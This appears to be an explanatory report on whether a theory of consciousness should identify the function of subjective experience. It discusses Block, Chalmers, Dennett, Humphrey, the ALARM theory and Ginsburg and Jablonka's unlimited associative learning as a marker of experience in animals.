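# Should a theory of consciousness say what subjective experience is for?

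## What is meant by experience, function and theory

Subjective experience, which philosophers also call phenomenal consciousness, is what it is like for a creature to be in a state such as seeing red, tasting coffee or being in pain. Many theories try to explain how it arises, but researchers disagree about whether such a theory must also say what experience does for the organisms that have it. Some, especially those who come from evolutionary biology, consider a theory incomplete if it leaves this out. Others think that experience may be an evolutionary by-product, or that its function is separate from what a theory of consciousness has to explain. People on both sides use "experience" and "function" in more than one sense, so both words need defining before the arguments can be weighed.

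### Three questions about a burnt hand

Suppose someone puts a hand on a hot stove. Nerve endings in the skin, called nociceptors, turn the heat into electrical signals, which travel along nerve fibres to the spinal cord. The path divides there, as *The causal efficacy of consciousness* describes for a burnt foot. Some signals pass through intermediate neurons to motor neurons, and the muscles jerk the limb away. Others cross the spinal cord and travel up to the brain, and at some point the person feels pain.

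When someone touches something hot, their hand pulls away before they feel the pain, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999). *Facets and mechanisms of adaptive pain behavior* reports that heat triggers the same reflex in anaesthetised animals. So the withdrawal does not require feeling pain, although pain could still cause slower, more deliberate movements.

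In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Consciousness* (2004), Robert Van Gulick sorts the problems of consciousness into three questions, the descriptive (What), the explanatory (How) and the functional (Why). For the burnt hand, the descriptive question is what the pain is like: burning, located in the palm, unpleasant, hard to ignore. The explanatory question is how activity in a nervous system gives rise to a feeling like that. The functional question is what the feeling is for, which includes the more basic question of whether it has any effects at all. Van Gulick admits that the division is crude. Someone who describes pain as hard to ignore, for example, has already said something about its role.

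*Neuronal CC chemokines*, a review of pain from nerve damage, points out that many people born unable to feel pain die in childhood from injuries or illnesses that went unnoticed. These deaths don't settle what the feeling of pain is for, because the condition typically takes away the nerve signals along with the feeling. They show how much it matters to detect damage, but leave open what the feeling adds to the detection.

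### Experience and access

In *Concepts of Consciousness*, the philosopher Ned Block calls consciousness a "mongrel concept" because one word covers several things. He compares it with "degree of heat", a term the seventeenth-century Florentine Experimenters used for both heat and temperature. When they compared two heat sources, one came out hotter if they tested whether each could melt paraffin, and the other came out hotter if they measured how much ice each could melt in a given time.

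Block separates phenomenal consciousness, which is experience in the sense already given, from access consciousness. He concedes that he cannot define phenomenal consciousness without circularity and can only offer synonyms and point to examples, such as seeing, smelling and having pains. For Block, a representation is access-conscious when it is "broadcast for free use in reasoning" and for direct rational control of action, including speech.

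Blindsight shows why Block includes the word "rational". People with this condition have damage to the primary visual cortex and say they see nothing in part of their visual field. When asked to guess whether an X or an O has flashed there, they are often right. The information affects what they do, but they cannot freely reason with it or act on it unprompted, so Block does not count it as access-conscious. He also describes a possible opposite case, in which someone has a vivid mental image but represses it. The image may keep its felt quality even though the person cannot think or talk about it.

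Block holds, controversially, that experience is distinct from any functional property. In *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, the introduction to a journal issue, Tecumseh Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025) reply that the distinction is conceptual and that experience and access may turn out to be two aspects of a single biological phenomenon.

Whoever is right, the distinction affects what counts as evidence. Access consciousness has a function more or less by definition, since Block defines it by what it makes possible. An argument that animals benefit from sharing information widely across their brains is therefore about access, and it applies to experience only with a further premise linking the two. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, David Chalmers (1995) complains that writers often skip this step, opening with the mystery of experience, presenting a theory of report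 or introspective access, and then announcing that consciousness is tractable after all.

The definition of experience mentions no function, but experience could still have one. Niikawa, Miyahara and colleagues (2022) point out in *Functions of consciousness* that laws of nature might connect experience with particular cognitive abilities. There may also be more than one function. In *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks consciousness is*, LeDoux (2025) distinguishes three kinds of human consciousness and considers a separate adaptive function for each.

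### What a function is

Biologists and philosophers of biology use "function" in two main senses. A trait's selected-effect function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it in the past. Its causal-role function is what it now contributes to the working of the system it belongs to. The two often coincide. A swallow's wing feathers help it fly, and selection favoured them for that. In the ostrich, the two now differ. Its ancestors flew, but Fitch and colleagues note that its wing feathers may now serve for temperature regulation or display.

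An adaptation is a trait that selection spread or maintained because one of its effects raised fitness. A by-product, or spandrel, exists only because it accompanies another trait that selection favoured. A by-product that later becomes useful has a causal-role function but no selected-effect function. Niikawa and colleagues suspect that researchers will have to work out what experience does now before they can say what it was selected for, because nobody can observe experience directly, as they can a feather.

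Chalmers uses "function" more broadly, for any causal role in producing behaviour, whether or not it benefits the organism. This is the usual sense in philosophy of mind, where a "functional explanation" of memory is an account of how a mechanism stores and retrieves information. Such an account need not include any claim about why remembering was beneficial on balance.

In 1961, the biologist Ernst Mayr drew a related distinction between proximate explanations, which concern how a trait works in an individual, and ultimate explanations, which concern why organisms evolved to be as they are. The physician Randolph Nesse (2018) explains in *Tinbergen's four questions* that Mayr's labels caused some confusion, because he called the study of proximate mechanisms "functional biology" although a trait's adaptive function belongs to its evolutionary explanation.

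In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen divided each half in two. The resulting four questions are now standard in the study of animal behaviour, and Fitch and colleagues propose them as the starting point for work on consciousness. Feathers are a good example because biologists have at least partial answers to all four.

| Question | What biologists have found about feathers | The same question about pain |
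|---|---|---|
| Mechanism (proximate) | Flight feathers are light, springy and asymmetrical, which helps the wing produce lift | Which processes in the nervous system produce the feeling? |
| Development (proximate) | Each feather grows out of a follicle, tip first | When in an individual's life does the feeling first occur? |
| Evolutionary history (ultimate) | Some dinosaurs had feathers before any had powered flight | Which lineages have the feeling, and when did it appear? |
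| Adaptive significance (ultimate) | Feathers hold in heat, shed water, serve in sexual display and make flight possible | What difference has the feeling made to survival and reproduction? |

Feathers also show how a trait's present use can mislead us about its origin. Fossils of feathered dinosaurs overturned the idea that feathers were unique to birds and that their origin was closely tied to that of birds and of flight. Naturalists had long held that view, according to *The origin and early evolution of feathers*. Similarly, if experience now helps people to plan, for example, it doesn't follow that it first spread for that reason.

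### Sorting claims about the function of consciousness

Theories of what consciousness does are hard to compare because their supporters often answer different questions. Niikawa and colleagues classify these theories along three dimensions: target, explanatory order, and necessity or sufficiency.

The target is the kind of consciousness at issue. A theorist may ask what a whole creature gains by being conscious, or what a single mental state, such as seeing a stove, does within the mind only when it is conscious. The theorist may also ask about a specific kind of experience or about whatever all experiences share. Pain might motivate people to protect a damaged part of the body, but that is not a plausible function of taste.

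Some disagreements about the function of consciousness shrink once it is clear what each side is calling conscious. The philosophers David Rosenthal and Uriah Kriegel are an example. Rosenthal has argued that consciousness has no significant function, and Kriegel that it gives a subject just enough information to know how to find out more about her current experience. Niikawa and colleagues take Rosenthal's claim to be about states such as thoughts and desires, and Kriegel's to be about the creature as a whole, so on their reading the two claims do not directly conflict.

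Explanatory order concerns whether a function explains consciousness or is explained by it. It is probably the most important of the three dimensions for the question of what experience is for. If a creature is conscious because its brain performs a certain function, Niikawa and colleagues call that function the functional basis of consciousness. If the creature can perform the function because it is conscious, the function is the functional contribution of consciousness.

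Someone who wants to know how a physical system comes to have experience should look for a functional basis, and then for the mechanism that performs it. A functional basis will not show whether experience survived natural selection because of what it does, since the basis could be extremely useful while the experience it produces does nothing. Answering that question requires finding a functional contribution made by the experience itself.

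Theorists do not always distinguish the basis of consciousness from its contribution. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, one of Niikawa and colleagues' examples, discusses what consciousness is good for, which suggests a contribution. He also describes the pattern of brain activity that makes information conscious, which suggests a basis. Elsewhere he writes that consciousness "is global information sharing", which identifies it with a function. If every kind of consciousness were identical with its function, the distinction between basis and contribution would be pointless, but Niikawa and colleagues think that view faces too many objections to be assumed.

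The same ambiguity affects experiments. When people can do a task only if they consciously see the stimulus, researchers have usually inferred that consciousness makes the task possible. But the correlation alone also fits the alternative, raised in *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, that the functions involved in the task make the stimulus conscious.

The remaining dimension is whether a function is necessary or sufficient for consciousness. A function is necessary if nothing can be conscious without it, and sufficient if anything that performs it is conscious. Niikawa and colleagues define both relations in terms of natural law. It is easy to give uninformative answers, since processing information is surely necessary and the ability to do everything David Chalmers can do (they call it "chalmerizing") is surely sufficient. They therefore recommend looking for the fullest description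 of what is necessary and the most minimal description of what is sufficient. The two descriptions need not match, since different creatures might become conscious by performing quite different functions.

An evolutionary explanation of experience does not require a function that is sufficient for experience. Flight is a function of a swallow's wing feathers even though bats and insects fly without feathers. Likewise, experience could have spread because it helped some animals to learn, even if other animals learn the same things without it.

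### The hard problem, Dennett's question and two thought experiments

Chalmers calls explaining attention, verbal report, the control of behaviour and similar abilities the "easy problems" of consciousness, though he expects solving them to take a century or two. They are easy because each is about how a system performs some function, so finding the mechanism solves it. Once biologists had shown how DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, nobody could sensibly say they still had to explain how DNA is a gene. The hard problem is to explain why experience accompanies these functions. Chalmers thinks that even if scientists had a mechanism for everything the burnt person does, says and remembers, they could still ask why the burn hurts. He allows that experience may have a function, but claims we cannot know in advance that explaining any particular function will also explain experience.

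The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that this problem distracted researchers from a better one. In *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, Dennett (2018) asks "And then what happens?" of anything that enters consciousness. He wants to know what its becoming conscious causes, enables or changes. He complained that researchers trace signals inwards from the senses until something becomes conscious, but pay little attention to the effects. On his view, answering this "hard question" would take the hard problem apart piece by piece. Fitch and colleagues rename it "Dennett's question" and want answers to both. For anyone who accepts Block's distinction, though, an answer that satisfied Dennett might still not explain experience, because Block likens Dennett's notion of consciousness to access.

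In philosophy, zombies are imaginary beings that lack experience but are otherwise just like us. A zombie that touched a hot stove would pull its hand away and complain of pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* defines them as exact physical duplicates of conscious people. Other writers imagine beings that match us only in behaviour or functional organisation, and many who think experience is physical accept that such beings might lack it. The possibility of an exact physical duplicate without experience is a much bigger problem for their view. Few people, if any, believe that zombies exist, and the dispute is over whether they are possible.

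Epiphenomenalism is the view that physical events cause experience but experience has no physical effects. In 1874 T. H. Huxley, who held this view, compared mental events to a locomotive's steam whistle, which contributes nothing to the engine's work. The main motivation for epiphenomenalism is causal closure, the principle that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. Epiphenomenalism is a stronger claim than the view that experience is an evolutionary by-product, since a by-product can still have effects.

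### Theories and positions

A theory of consciousness may address any or all of Van Gulick's three questions. Integrated information theory, for instance, ties consciousness to how differentiated and integrated a system's parts are. Niikawa and colleagues read it as an account of the functional basis of consciousness. That reading would leave open what experience itself contributes.

In this report, the function demand is the claim that a theory of consciousness should identify the function of experience. In its strong form, every adequate theory must do so. In its conditional form, a theory must do so only if experience has a function. In its heuristic form, looking for a function is simply a good way to do research. Some who do not accept the strong form hold that experience is or may be a by-product. Others hold that a theory could explain why experience exists without explaining what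 it is good for.

These positions overlap with older ones about mind and matter. Physicalists hold that experience is physical or wholly constituted by something physical, and many of them are functionalists, who identify it with a functional role. Property dualists hold that experiences are non-physical properties of physical things such as brains, and some of them are epiphenomenalists. Interactionist dualists also think experience is non-physical, but they hold that it acts on the body. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* also covers panpsychism, the view that everything is conscious to some degree, and eliminativism, the view that nothing fits the philosophers' notion of phenomenal consciousness, so there is no hard problem to solve.

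## The case for requiring a function

Suppose biologists discovered that experience is a by-product and has never helped any animal to survive. Under the strong form of the function demand, no theory of consciousness could then be adequate, because no theorist could correctly identify a function. The strong form therefore assumes that experience has one. Under the conditional form, a theory could be complete if it explained how experience arises and stated that it has no function. The heuristic form would also remain defensible, since looking for a function might still have been the best way to learn that there wasn't one.

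The heuristic form is the easiest to accept, and some researchers require nothing stronger. In *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness*, Cabral-Calderin, Hechavarria and Melloni (2025) admit that nobody knows definitively what consciousness does. They assume that it matters for adaptive behaviour because this gives them predictions to test across species and stages of development.

De Weerd and Dung (2025) argue in *How to Live in the Moment* that evolutionary thinking is good at producing hypotheses but cannot settle much by itself. Like Niikawa and colleagues, they think researchers first need some idea of what experience does now, and they expect the evidence for this to come mainly from experiments on living people and animals.

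Of the four main arguments for the function demand, only one aims at the strong form.

### Explaining a trait and finding it in other animals

Biologists do not usually consider a trait well understood until they have asked what it is good for. Fitch and colleagues apply this standard to consciousness and want the answers to Tinbergen's four questions to fit together. If consciousness depends on the neocortex, for instance, only mammals have it, because only mammals have a neocortex. If it depends on the brainstem, fishes, frogs and birds probably have it too, and it must have first benefited much older animals.

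This is a good reason to ask what function consciousness has, but it may have none. In an encyclopedia chapter also called *Functions of Consciousness*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2008) names the colour of blood and the shape of the human chin as features that natural selection probably did not favour. Physiologists can explain why blood is red by describing haemoglobin, the pigment that carries oxygen, and they don't need to show that redness is useful.

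Tinbergen's questions also apply more to a field of research than to each theory in it. A biologist can give a good account of how a follicle builds a feather without mentioning flight. So the argument supports the conditional form, and even that form requires only someone in the field, rather than every theorist, to look for a function.

Fitch and colleagues also argue, more practically, that if consciousness has a function, researchers can check whether members of a species perform it. This would help most with animals whose brains are unlike ours. Birds have no neocortex, but they integrate information with other circuits, and the brains of octopuses and insects differ in other ways. A researcher who looked only for human anatomy would rule out all these animals, even though their brains might perform the same function. The choice of test also has consequences for animal welfare. Fitch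 and colleagues complain that the law protects mammals more than birds, and fishes hardly at all, because people judge animals by how similar they seem to humans.

The test would work only if no animal could perform the function without experience. An insect might do unconsciously what a mammal does by feeling, just as bats fly without feathers. This is hard to rule out without circular reasoning when the animals cannot describe their experience.

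Researchers also do not have to know what experience is for before they can study it in animals. In one line of work that Fitch and colleagues describe, experimenters trained monkeys to hold a button down whenever they saw a face, then showed a face to one eye and a house to the other. People in this situation say that they see the face and the house alternately, and the monkeys alternately pressed and released the button. Recordings from the monkeys' neurons and scans of human brains showed similar activity underlying the switching. The experimenters had to assume that the button presses tracked what the monkeys experienced, but they did not need a theory of why monkeys have experience at all. The prospect of a better test for animals therefore supports the heuristic form of the requirement, which is to look for a function. Seth similarly writes that the scientific study of consciousness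 becomes "even more difficult than it already is", rather than impossible, without any defensible function.

### Cohen and Dennett's perfect experiment

Cohen and Dennett go much further in *Consciousness cannot be separated from function* (2011), arguing that a theory which separates experience from function cannot be tested and so is not scientific.

The best-known theory they criticize is the local recurrency theory, which they attribute to Block and the neuroscientist Victor Lamme. On this theory, people experience a stimulus when areas of the visual cortex pass signals about it back and forth. Access also requires this activity to spread to the frontal cortex, which supports memory and speech. Someone could therefore experience a stimulus without having access to it.

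Supporters of such theories often cite George Sperling's 1960 experiments. People who briefly saw 9 to 12 letters could name only some of them. But when a cue indicated which part of the display to report, they could name every letter in that part. Block and Lamme conclude that people experience all the letters but have access to only a few. Cohen and Dennett think instead that the brain stores the other letters unconsciously until the cue directs attention to them. They point to a later version of the experiment in which experimenters unexpectedly replaced some letters with letter-like shapes, and participants still claimed to see only letters.

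To test whether a better experiment could decide the matter, Cohen and Dennett imagine the most drastic one possible. Future surgeons cut every connection between the colour areas of a patient's visual cortex and the higher areas that handle attention, language and decisions. The colour areas keep working exactly as before, and the rest of her visual system stays intact. The activity that is enough for colour experience, according to a theory of this kind, continues in her brain, so the theory implies that she still experiences colour.

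The researchers now show her a red apple. She recognises it as an apple, because the areas that process shape are still connected to the areas she needs for speech, but she says that it has no colour. They tell her that her colour areas are active, but when she concentrates on the apple she still sees no colour. If this shade of red used to excite her, it no longer does, because the surgery has also cut off her emotional reaction to colour, which Cohen and Dennett count as a function. A supporter of the theory has to say that she is experiencing red but cannot tell. Cohen and Dennett ask what could count against the theory if her denial doesn't.

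They also consider whether the isolated colour area might have its own experience. They say that connecting it to a loudspeaker would produce no reports, because the area cannot select a thought or decide how to express it. Connecting it to a device with those abilities probably would produce reports of red, but only because the device would supply the functions that consciousness needs. They do not think consciousness requires behaviour. On their view, a completely paralysed patient can be conscious as long as she can still do things like attend to what she hears and hold it in memory.

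The weak point in this argument is that both sides expect the patient to deny seeing red, either because the surgeons have cut the route from her experience to her speech or because she has no experience of red to report. We therefore can't use her denial to choose between the two theories, but we might be able to use other evidence.

The neuroscientists Johannes Fahrenfort and Victor Lamme commented on the article in *A true science of consciousness explains phenomenology* (2012). Cohen and Dennett answered in *Response to Fahrenfort and Lamme* (2012) with an imaginary conversation in which the two critics insist to a patient that he is conscious of a red he says he can't see. In *Cohen and Dennett on reportability* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel compares this patient with a man who says the table in front of him is empty while scientists watching through cameras in another room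 tell him there is an apple on it. Whom we should believe depends on how good the cameras are and whether anything, such as a blind spot, could explain the man's mistake. Schwitzgebel thinks we should weigh reports of experience in the same way. In the perfect experiment, the surgery itself would be an excellent explanation for a mistaken report.

Researchers would still need an equivalent of the cameras, built from cases in which they trust people's reports. If one kind of activity in the visual cortex accompanied every colour experience that people reported, and explained better than any rival which colours look alike, that would be some reason to think that the same activity produces colour experience in the patient. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post compares this to the case of light. People once thought that light was visible by nature, but electromagnetic theory explained so much else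 that physicists could persuade them that invisible light exists. The commenter adds that no current theory of consciousness has earned that kind of trust.

A further difficulty is that all indirect evidence of this kind comes from people who have access to their experiences, so it also fits a theory on which experience requires both the activity in the visual cortex and access. Researchers would have to choose between the two theories by asking which is simpler or explains more. They could reasonably favour one, but would be unlikely to prove it.

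In a reply that Schwitzgebel posted for them, Cohen and Dennett say that a subject's words are not the ultimate test of consciousness, since people often overestimate how much they see. They object that nobody has explained what distinguishes experience without access from ordinary unconscious processing. That challenge is fair, but it concerns a lack of support, and a theory that lacks support can still be testable. Researchers have continued to treat the question as empirical. *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness* (Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues, 2025) describes a field still divided between sensory and cognitive theories, with data in favour of both.

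Even if Cohen and Dennett were right about testability, their argument would exclude fewer theories than they suggest. The philosopher Ian Phillips points out in *Methodological Puzzle of Consciousness* that it shows at most that consciousness without any function is an unscientific hypothesis. It doesn't show that experience requires access for reasoning and report, because there are other psychological functions, including the emotional reactions that Cohen and Dennett mention.

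Cohen and Dennett's conclusion also concerns a different kind of function from the one in the function demand. They want theories to specify which functions are necessary for consciousness to arise, which Niikawa and colleagues call a functional basis rather than a functional contribution. A theorist could hold that attention and working memory together produce experience, make testable predictions about when they do so, and have no opinion on whether experience then does anything. Cohen and Dennett would reject this separation, because they think being conscious of something is nothing more than having such functions engaged with it. Anyone who agrees with them will accept the strong form, but for everyone else the perfect experiment leaves open whether a theory must say what experience is for.

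### Humphrey's presumption

In *Phenomenal consciousness*, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey (2025) assumes from the start that experience is useful. He writes that such a surprising faculty "can hardly be a mere byproduct of brain complexity". In 1890, William James likewise presumed that consciousness, which looked to him like an extra organ, helped its owner in the struggle for existence.

Humphrey applies the standard to his own work. He proposes that sensations began as bodily reactions, such as an early animal's wriggle away from something harmful. Animals later came to monitor the commands for these reactions, and so could tell what was happening to them. Eventually the commands stopped producing movement and fed back into the brain's map of the body, creating loops of activity that the animal experiences as sensation. Humphrey considers this explanation "seriously incomplete" until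 he can say what advantage the final stages brought. He answers that experience gives an animal a sense of self.

Our surprise at experience is weak evidence that it has a function, since the surprise may only reflect our inability to explain how a brain could produce experience. The complexity of experience is better evidence. Nobody thinks that eyes are an accident, and Seth observes that biologists suspect by-products more readily among simple features than among complex ones. But natural selection could have favoured complex brains for what they enable animals to do, and experience might simply come with such brains. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whom Humphrey quotes as an opponent, called consciousness "chronically unemployed" because, as far as anybody knew, our minds could do everything they do without it.

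Fitch and colleagues offer some evidence for Humphrey's side: disturbances of consciousness, as in schizophrenia and dementia, lead to clearly dysfunctional behaviour, which suggests that undisturbed consciousness does something useful. But these illnesses also alter much else in the brain, which could explain the behaviour instead. The evidence from the deaths of people born unable to feel pain has the same weakness.

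To show that a trait really is an adaptation, biologists need a good deal more. Seth lists five kinds of evidence, which he takes from the philosopher of biology Robert Brandon:

- that selection occurred
- an ecological explanation of why the trait was an advantage
- that offspring inherit it
- how the ancestral population was structured
- that organisms with the trait descended from organisms without it

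He says it is difficult even to imagine fossils that would be relevant to experience. Critics of adaptationism would add that biologists are too quick to presume that traits are useful.

Humphrey's presumption still gives those who accept the conditional form a reason to think that the condition is met. It cannot support the strong form, because a presumption may turn out to be wrong.

### Newen and Montemayor's three functions

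In *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, Newen and Montemayor (2025) use the demand to criticise existing theories, arguing that none of the leading ones gives evolution a major part in explaining consciousness. De Weerd and Dung interpret them as requiring any adequate theory to give consciousness a plausible function that matters for survival, which is close to the strong form of the demand. Newen and Montemayor's own ALARM theory distinguishes three phenomena and gives each a function.

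Newen and Montemayor call the oldest phenomenon basic arousal, and define it as sensitivity to pain, pleasure and similar states without focused attention. Its function is to raise an alarm. When an animal warms up gradually, sweating and other slow adjustments keep its temperature within a safe range, but sudden intense heat calls for an immediate reaction. They accept that a person's hand leaves a hot stove before the pain begins. They think the pain matters afterwards, because it keeps the hand away from the stove and makes the person rest it while it heals. The pain also warns of unfamiliar dangers and lets the person learn from a single burn.

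General alertness adds the ability to pick out one thing and concentrate on it. It helps animals learn more specific regularities and weigh one harm against another. For example, someone carrying a very hot plate may hold on to it because they could lose their job if they dropped it.

Reflexive self-consciousness is awareness of one's own mental states or those of other people, and its function is long-term planning that takes those states into account. With this ability, the person might hold on to the plate just to impress others with how much pain they can stand. Newen and Montemayor regard reflexive self-consciousness as general alertness directed at a new subject matter, so their theory has three functions but only two basic kinds of experience.

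Newen and Montemayor criticize three theories, including integrated information theory. That theory identifies consciousness with integrated information, so integration is what consciousness is rather than something it does. They consider the theory compatible with evolution but unconnected to it, because its measure of consciousness leaves out evolutionary functions and disadvantages.

According to global workspace theory, consciousness makes information from one part of the brain available to many others. Some critics accept this as a function of general alertness but object that the theory leaves out basic arousal.

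Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious when the mind represents that state in a suitable way. David Rosenthal, who defends one of them, thinks that the consciousness of mental states is probably a by-product. In Hakwan Lau's more recent version, consciousness serves to distinguish real sensory signals from noise. Newen and Montemayor reply that a person can register a signal well enough to act on it without experiencing it, as blindsight shows. They also believe these theories overlook basic arousal.

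Global workspace theory and Lau's theory do propose a function, but Newen and Montemayor's main objection is that they leave out an older kind of experience that does not need the cortex. The strength of this objection depends on the evidence that such experience exists. They cite children born without a cortex, who show comfort and distress, and cats that could find their way around and solve a visual task in a maze after surgeons had removed the cortex. In another experiment, researchers woke anaesthetised macaques by stimulating the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, and the animals lost consciousness again when the stimulation stopped. While awake, the macaques reacted to painful stimuli but could not do tasks that demanded focused attention.

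None of these subjects could say what they felt. Animals under anaesthesia also pull away from heat, so a reaction to something harmful does not show that an animal feels it. A supporter of global workspace theory could accept all these observations and still deny that they involve experience.

It is also unclear how much of what basic arousal does requires feeling. Newen and Montemayor concede that an animal could in principle have an alarm without consciousness. An unconscious signal that lasted as long as the injury might also make the animal protect a burnt limb. De Weerd and Dung raise this objection against the philosopher Walter Veit's related theory that conscious feelings evolved to help animals choose between competing actions. They say his evolutionary argument shows, at most, that animals needed some way of evaluating their options, and leaves open what consciousness added to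 it. They suggest it would help to find a brain mechanism that is important for such choices and behaves differently when people perceive a stimulus consciously. The ALARM theory comes closest to this kind of test with its claim that unconscious learning typically cannot work from a single event.

The psychiatrist Bruno Forti (2025), in *What is consciousness and what it is for*, sets stricter conditions. A function of consciousness must be closely related to the properties of experience, must solve problems that are difficult for unconscious brains, and must not be computational. The first condition sensibly guards against crediting experience with what unconscious processes do. The last is much harder to defend. Forti reasons that if a computation produced experience, the computation would perform the whole function and experience would be a side effect. But if the computation partly constitutes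 experience, as many physicalists believe, the function can belong to both.

### False, incomplete or silent

A theory's failure to give experience a function proves little by itself, as Newen and Montemayor's criticism of integrated information theory shows. By their own account, the theory is compatible with evolution, so it omits a function without contradicting anything biologists know about what experience is for. A theory would be false if it implied, for example, that experience could not help animals learn, and experiments showed that it does. But as de Weerd and Dung argue, critics would need evidence for the function that did not come from their own theory.

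Whether a theory of consciousness is incomplete if it doesn't say what experience is for depends on what the theory is meant to explain, and on whether experience has a function at all. Humphrey set out to explain why sensations evolved, so leaving out their benefits would have been a serious gap by his own standards. Someone who wants to know only which brain activity produces experience is more like the biologist studying follicles. If experience does have a function, that person's theory won't explain everything about consciousness, but it could still fully answer the question it was meant to answer.

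Unlike theories that leave the question out, Rosenthal's says that the consciousness of mental states has little function. His critics therefore have to show that this answer is wrong, and for that they need a convincing example of something that experience does.

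## Proposals that experience serves learning and flexible action

Researchers who propose a function for experience most often point to flexible behaviour. Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2016), in *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*, describe a broad agreement that consciousness integrates information, resolves ambiguities and enables novel, goal-directed behaviour. This "integration consensus" fits everyday life fairly well. Someone driving home by the usual road can think about other things, but has to concentrate when the road is closed.

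However, the philosopher Irina Mikhalevich points out in *Consciousness at sea* (2025) that biologists can tell much the same evolutionary stories about cognition alone. Any animal with a complicated, mobile body has to combine information from its senses, keep track of its own movements and choose between actions. Anyone who thinks experience evolved for these purposes therefore has to show what it contributes "over and above" the information processing.

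### Limited and unlimited learning

The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have made the most detailed proposal of this kind. They think experience evolved together with a powerful form of learning, which they call unlimited associative learning (UAL).

In associative learning, an animal links two events, such as a buzzer and the arrival of food, or links an action to its result, such as pressing a lever and getting food. Simple versions are common and do not seem to need experience. Even cats without a midbrain or forebrain slowly learned which of two tones came before a shock, according to *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*

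Some animals may be capable of only limited learning. Bronfman and colleagues report that the sea slug *Aplysia californica* can only strengthen or weaken links between stimuli that already trigger its reflexes. The nematode worm *C. elegans* can associate the separate features of a stimulus with a reward, but nobody has shown that it can learn about a particular combination of them.

Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, list five features that distinguish UAL from these limited forms:

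- **Compound stimuli.** The animal can learn about a pattern of features, such as a black-and-yellow buzzing object with a certain smell.
- **Novel stimuli.** The pattern can be one that triggers no reflex and that the animal has never associated with anything good or bad.
- **Second-order conditioning.** Once the animal has learned to value a stimulus, it can use that stimulus to learn about others, and so build up long chains.
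- **Trace conditioning.** The animal can link two events even if the first is over before the second begins.
- **Flexible values.** The animal quickly changes its behaviour when something good turns bad, or the reverse.

An imaginary bee can illustrate all five. Suppose it finds that blue flowers and lemon-scented flowers both taste bitter, but that blue flowers with a lemon scent hold sweet nectar. A bee that added up what it had learned about the colour and the scent would expect the combination to be worse than either. To get the nectar, it has to treat the combination as a distinct stimulus. If it had no earlier associations with such flowers, it has learned about a stimulus that is both compound and novel.

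Now suppose the bee often passes a striped post just before it reaches some of these flowers, but only on days when other insects have emptied them, so it has never had nectar after passing the post. The bee may still start to fly towards the post, because it leads to flowers that have themselves become attractive. This is second-order conditioning, in which associations can form between events "that are never directly paired" (Gostolupce, Lay and colleagues, 2022, *Understanding Associative Learning Through Higher-Order Conditioning*). If the post is out of sight before the flowers come into view, the bee also has to link the two across a gap in time. If spiders move into the flowers, a bee with flexible values will soon stop heading for the post.

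The learning is "unlimited" in that an animal could form far more associations than it will ever have time for. Birch and colleagues expect the five features to develop and evolve together, because in the wild each is of little use without the others. For example, to compare two flowers, the bee has to remember one while it examines the other, and it needs the same ability to bridge gaps in time. They predict that a brain injury that impairs one feature will also impair others to some extent, but perhaps spare simpler learning.

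### Why learning might be a sign of experience

Ginsburg and Jablonka took their strategy from research on the origin of life. The Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti listed capacities, such as metabolism, growth, reproduction and maintaining a boundary, that together are enough to make something alive. He then looked for a single capacity that a system could have only if it had all of these. He chose unlimited heredity, the ability to pass on an open-ended range of variations, as organisms do with DNA. Biologists can ask when unlimited heredity began even if they disagree about what life is.

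For experience, Birch and colleagues list eight hallmarks. A creature that has them all can:

- make information available throughout its brain
- bind features into whole objects
- attend to some things and ignore others
- represent the world and its own body
- integrate information over time
- evaluate what it perceives
- act through a body
- distinguish itself from everything else

Their argument has two premises. The first is that any living organism with all eight hallmarks has experience, and the second is that no organism could have evolved UAL without all eight. If both are true, any animal that evolved UAL has experience.

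The example of the bee makes the second premise plausible. A bee could not learn about blue, lemon-scented flowers without binding the colour to the scent and picking the flower out from its background. It would also have to distinguish a moving flower from one that only seems to move because the bee is flying past.

The first premise is much riskier. Birch and colleagues present it as a consensus underlying the disagreements between theories, but they acknowledge that higher-order theorists reject it. On a higher-order theory, a creature with all eight hallmarks still lacks experience if it cannot represent its own mental states. Birch and colleagues reply that nobody has convincing evidence for this extra requirement. They may be right, but it is also hard to find evidence that the eight hallmarks are enough, because only people can tell us about their experience, and people can also represent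 their own mental states.

Unlimited associative learning (UAL) is evidence that an animal has experience, but an animal without it may still have experience. Ginsburg and Jablonka think newborn babies have experience even though they cannot yet learn in this way, because babies are born with brains that evolved for UAL. The argument covers only organisms that evolved the ability, so a computer program that people designed to learn equally well without experience would not refute it.

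Even a perfect marker of experience would not reveal what experience does. Haemoglobin, for example, is a marker of red blood, but it benefits animals by carrying oxygen, not by making their blood red. In 2016, Bronfman and colleagues thought it misleading to ask for the function of consciousness, and they did not claim that unlimited associative learning (UAL) was its function. In their view, an organism's parts have functions because they help it survive and reproduce, but life itself has no function, and consciousness is like life in this respect.

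Ginsburg and Jablonka have since become more willing to talk about functions. In *Consciousness: its goals, its functions and the emergence of a new category of selection* (Jablonka and Ginsburg, 2025), they write that for anyone who accepts UAL as a marker of consciousness, the advantages of UAL are also some of the functions of consciousness. These include recognising a scene from a fragment of it, keeping a plan in mind and making educated guesses in new conditions. To get from the marker to these functions, though, they need to show that experience helps produce these advantages and isn't just a by-product of the processes that do.

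### Which animals have it, and since when

Ginsburg and Jablonka attribute unlimited associative learning (UAL) to most or all vertebrates, some arthropods (including honeybees and fruit flies), and octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. They have found no good evidence of it in flatworms, nematodes or *Aplysia*, but they warn that researchers have closely studied learning in few species from these groups. Pond snails, for instance, have shown second-order conditioning with simple tastes.

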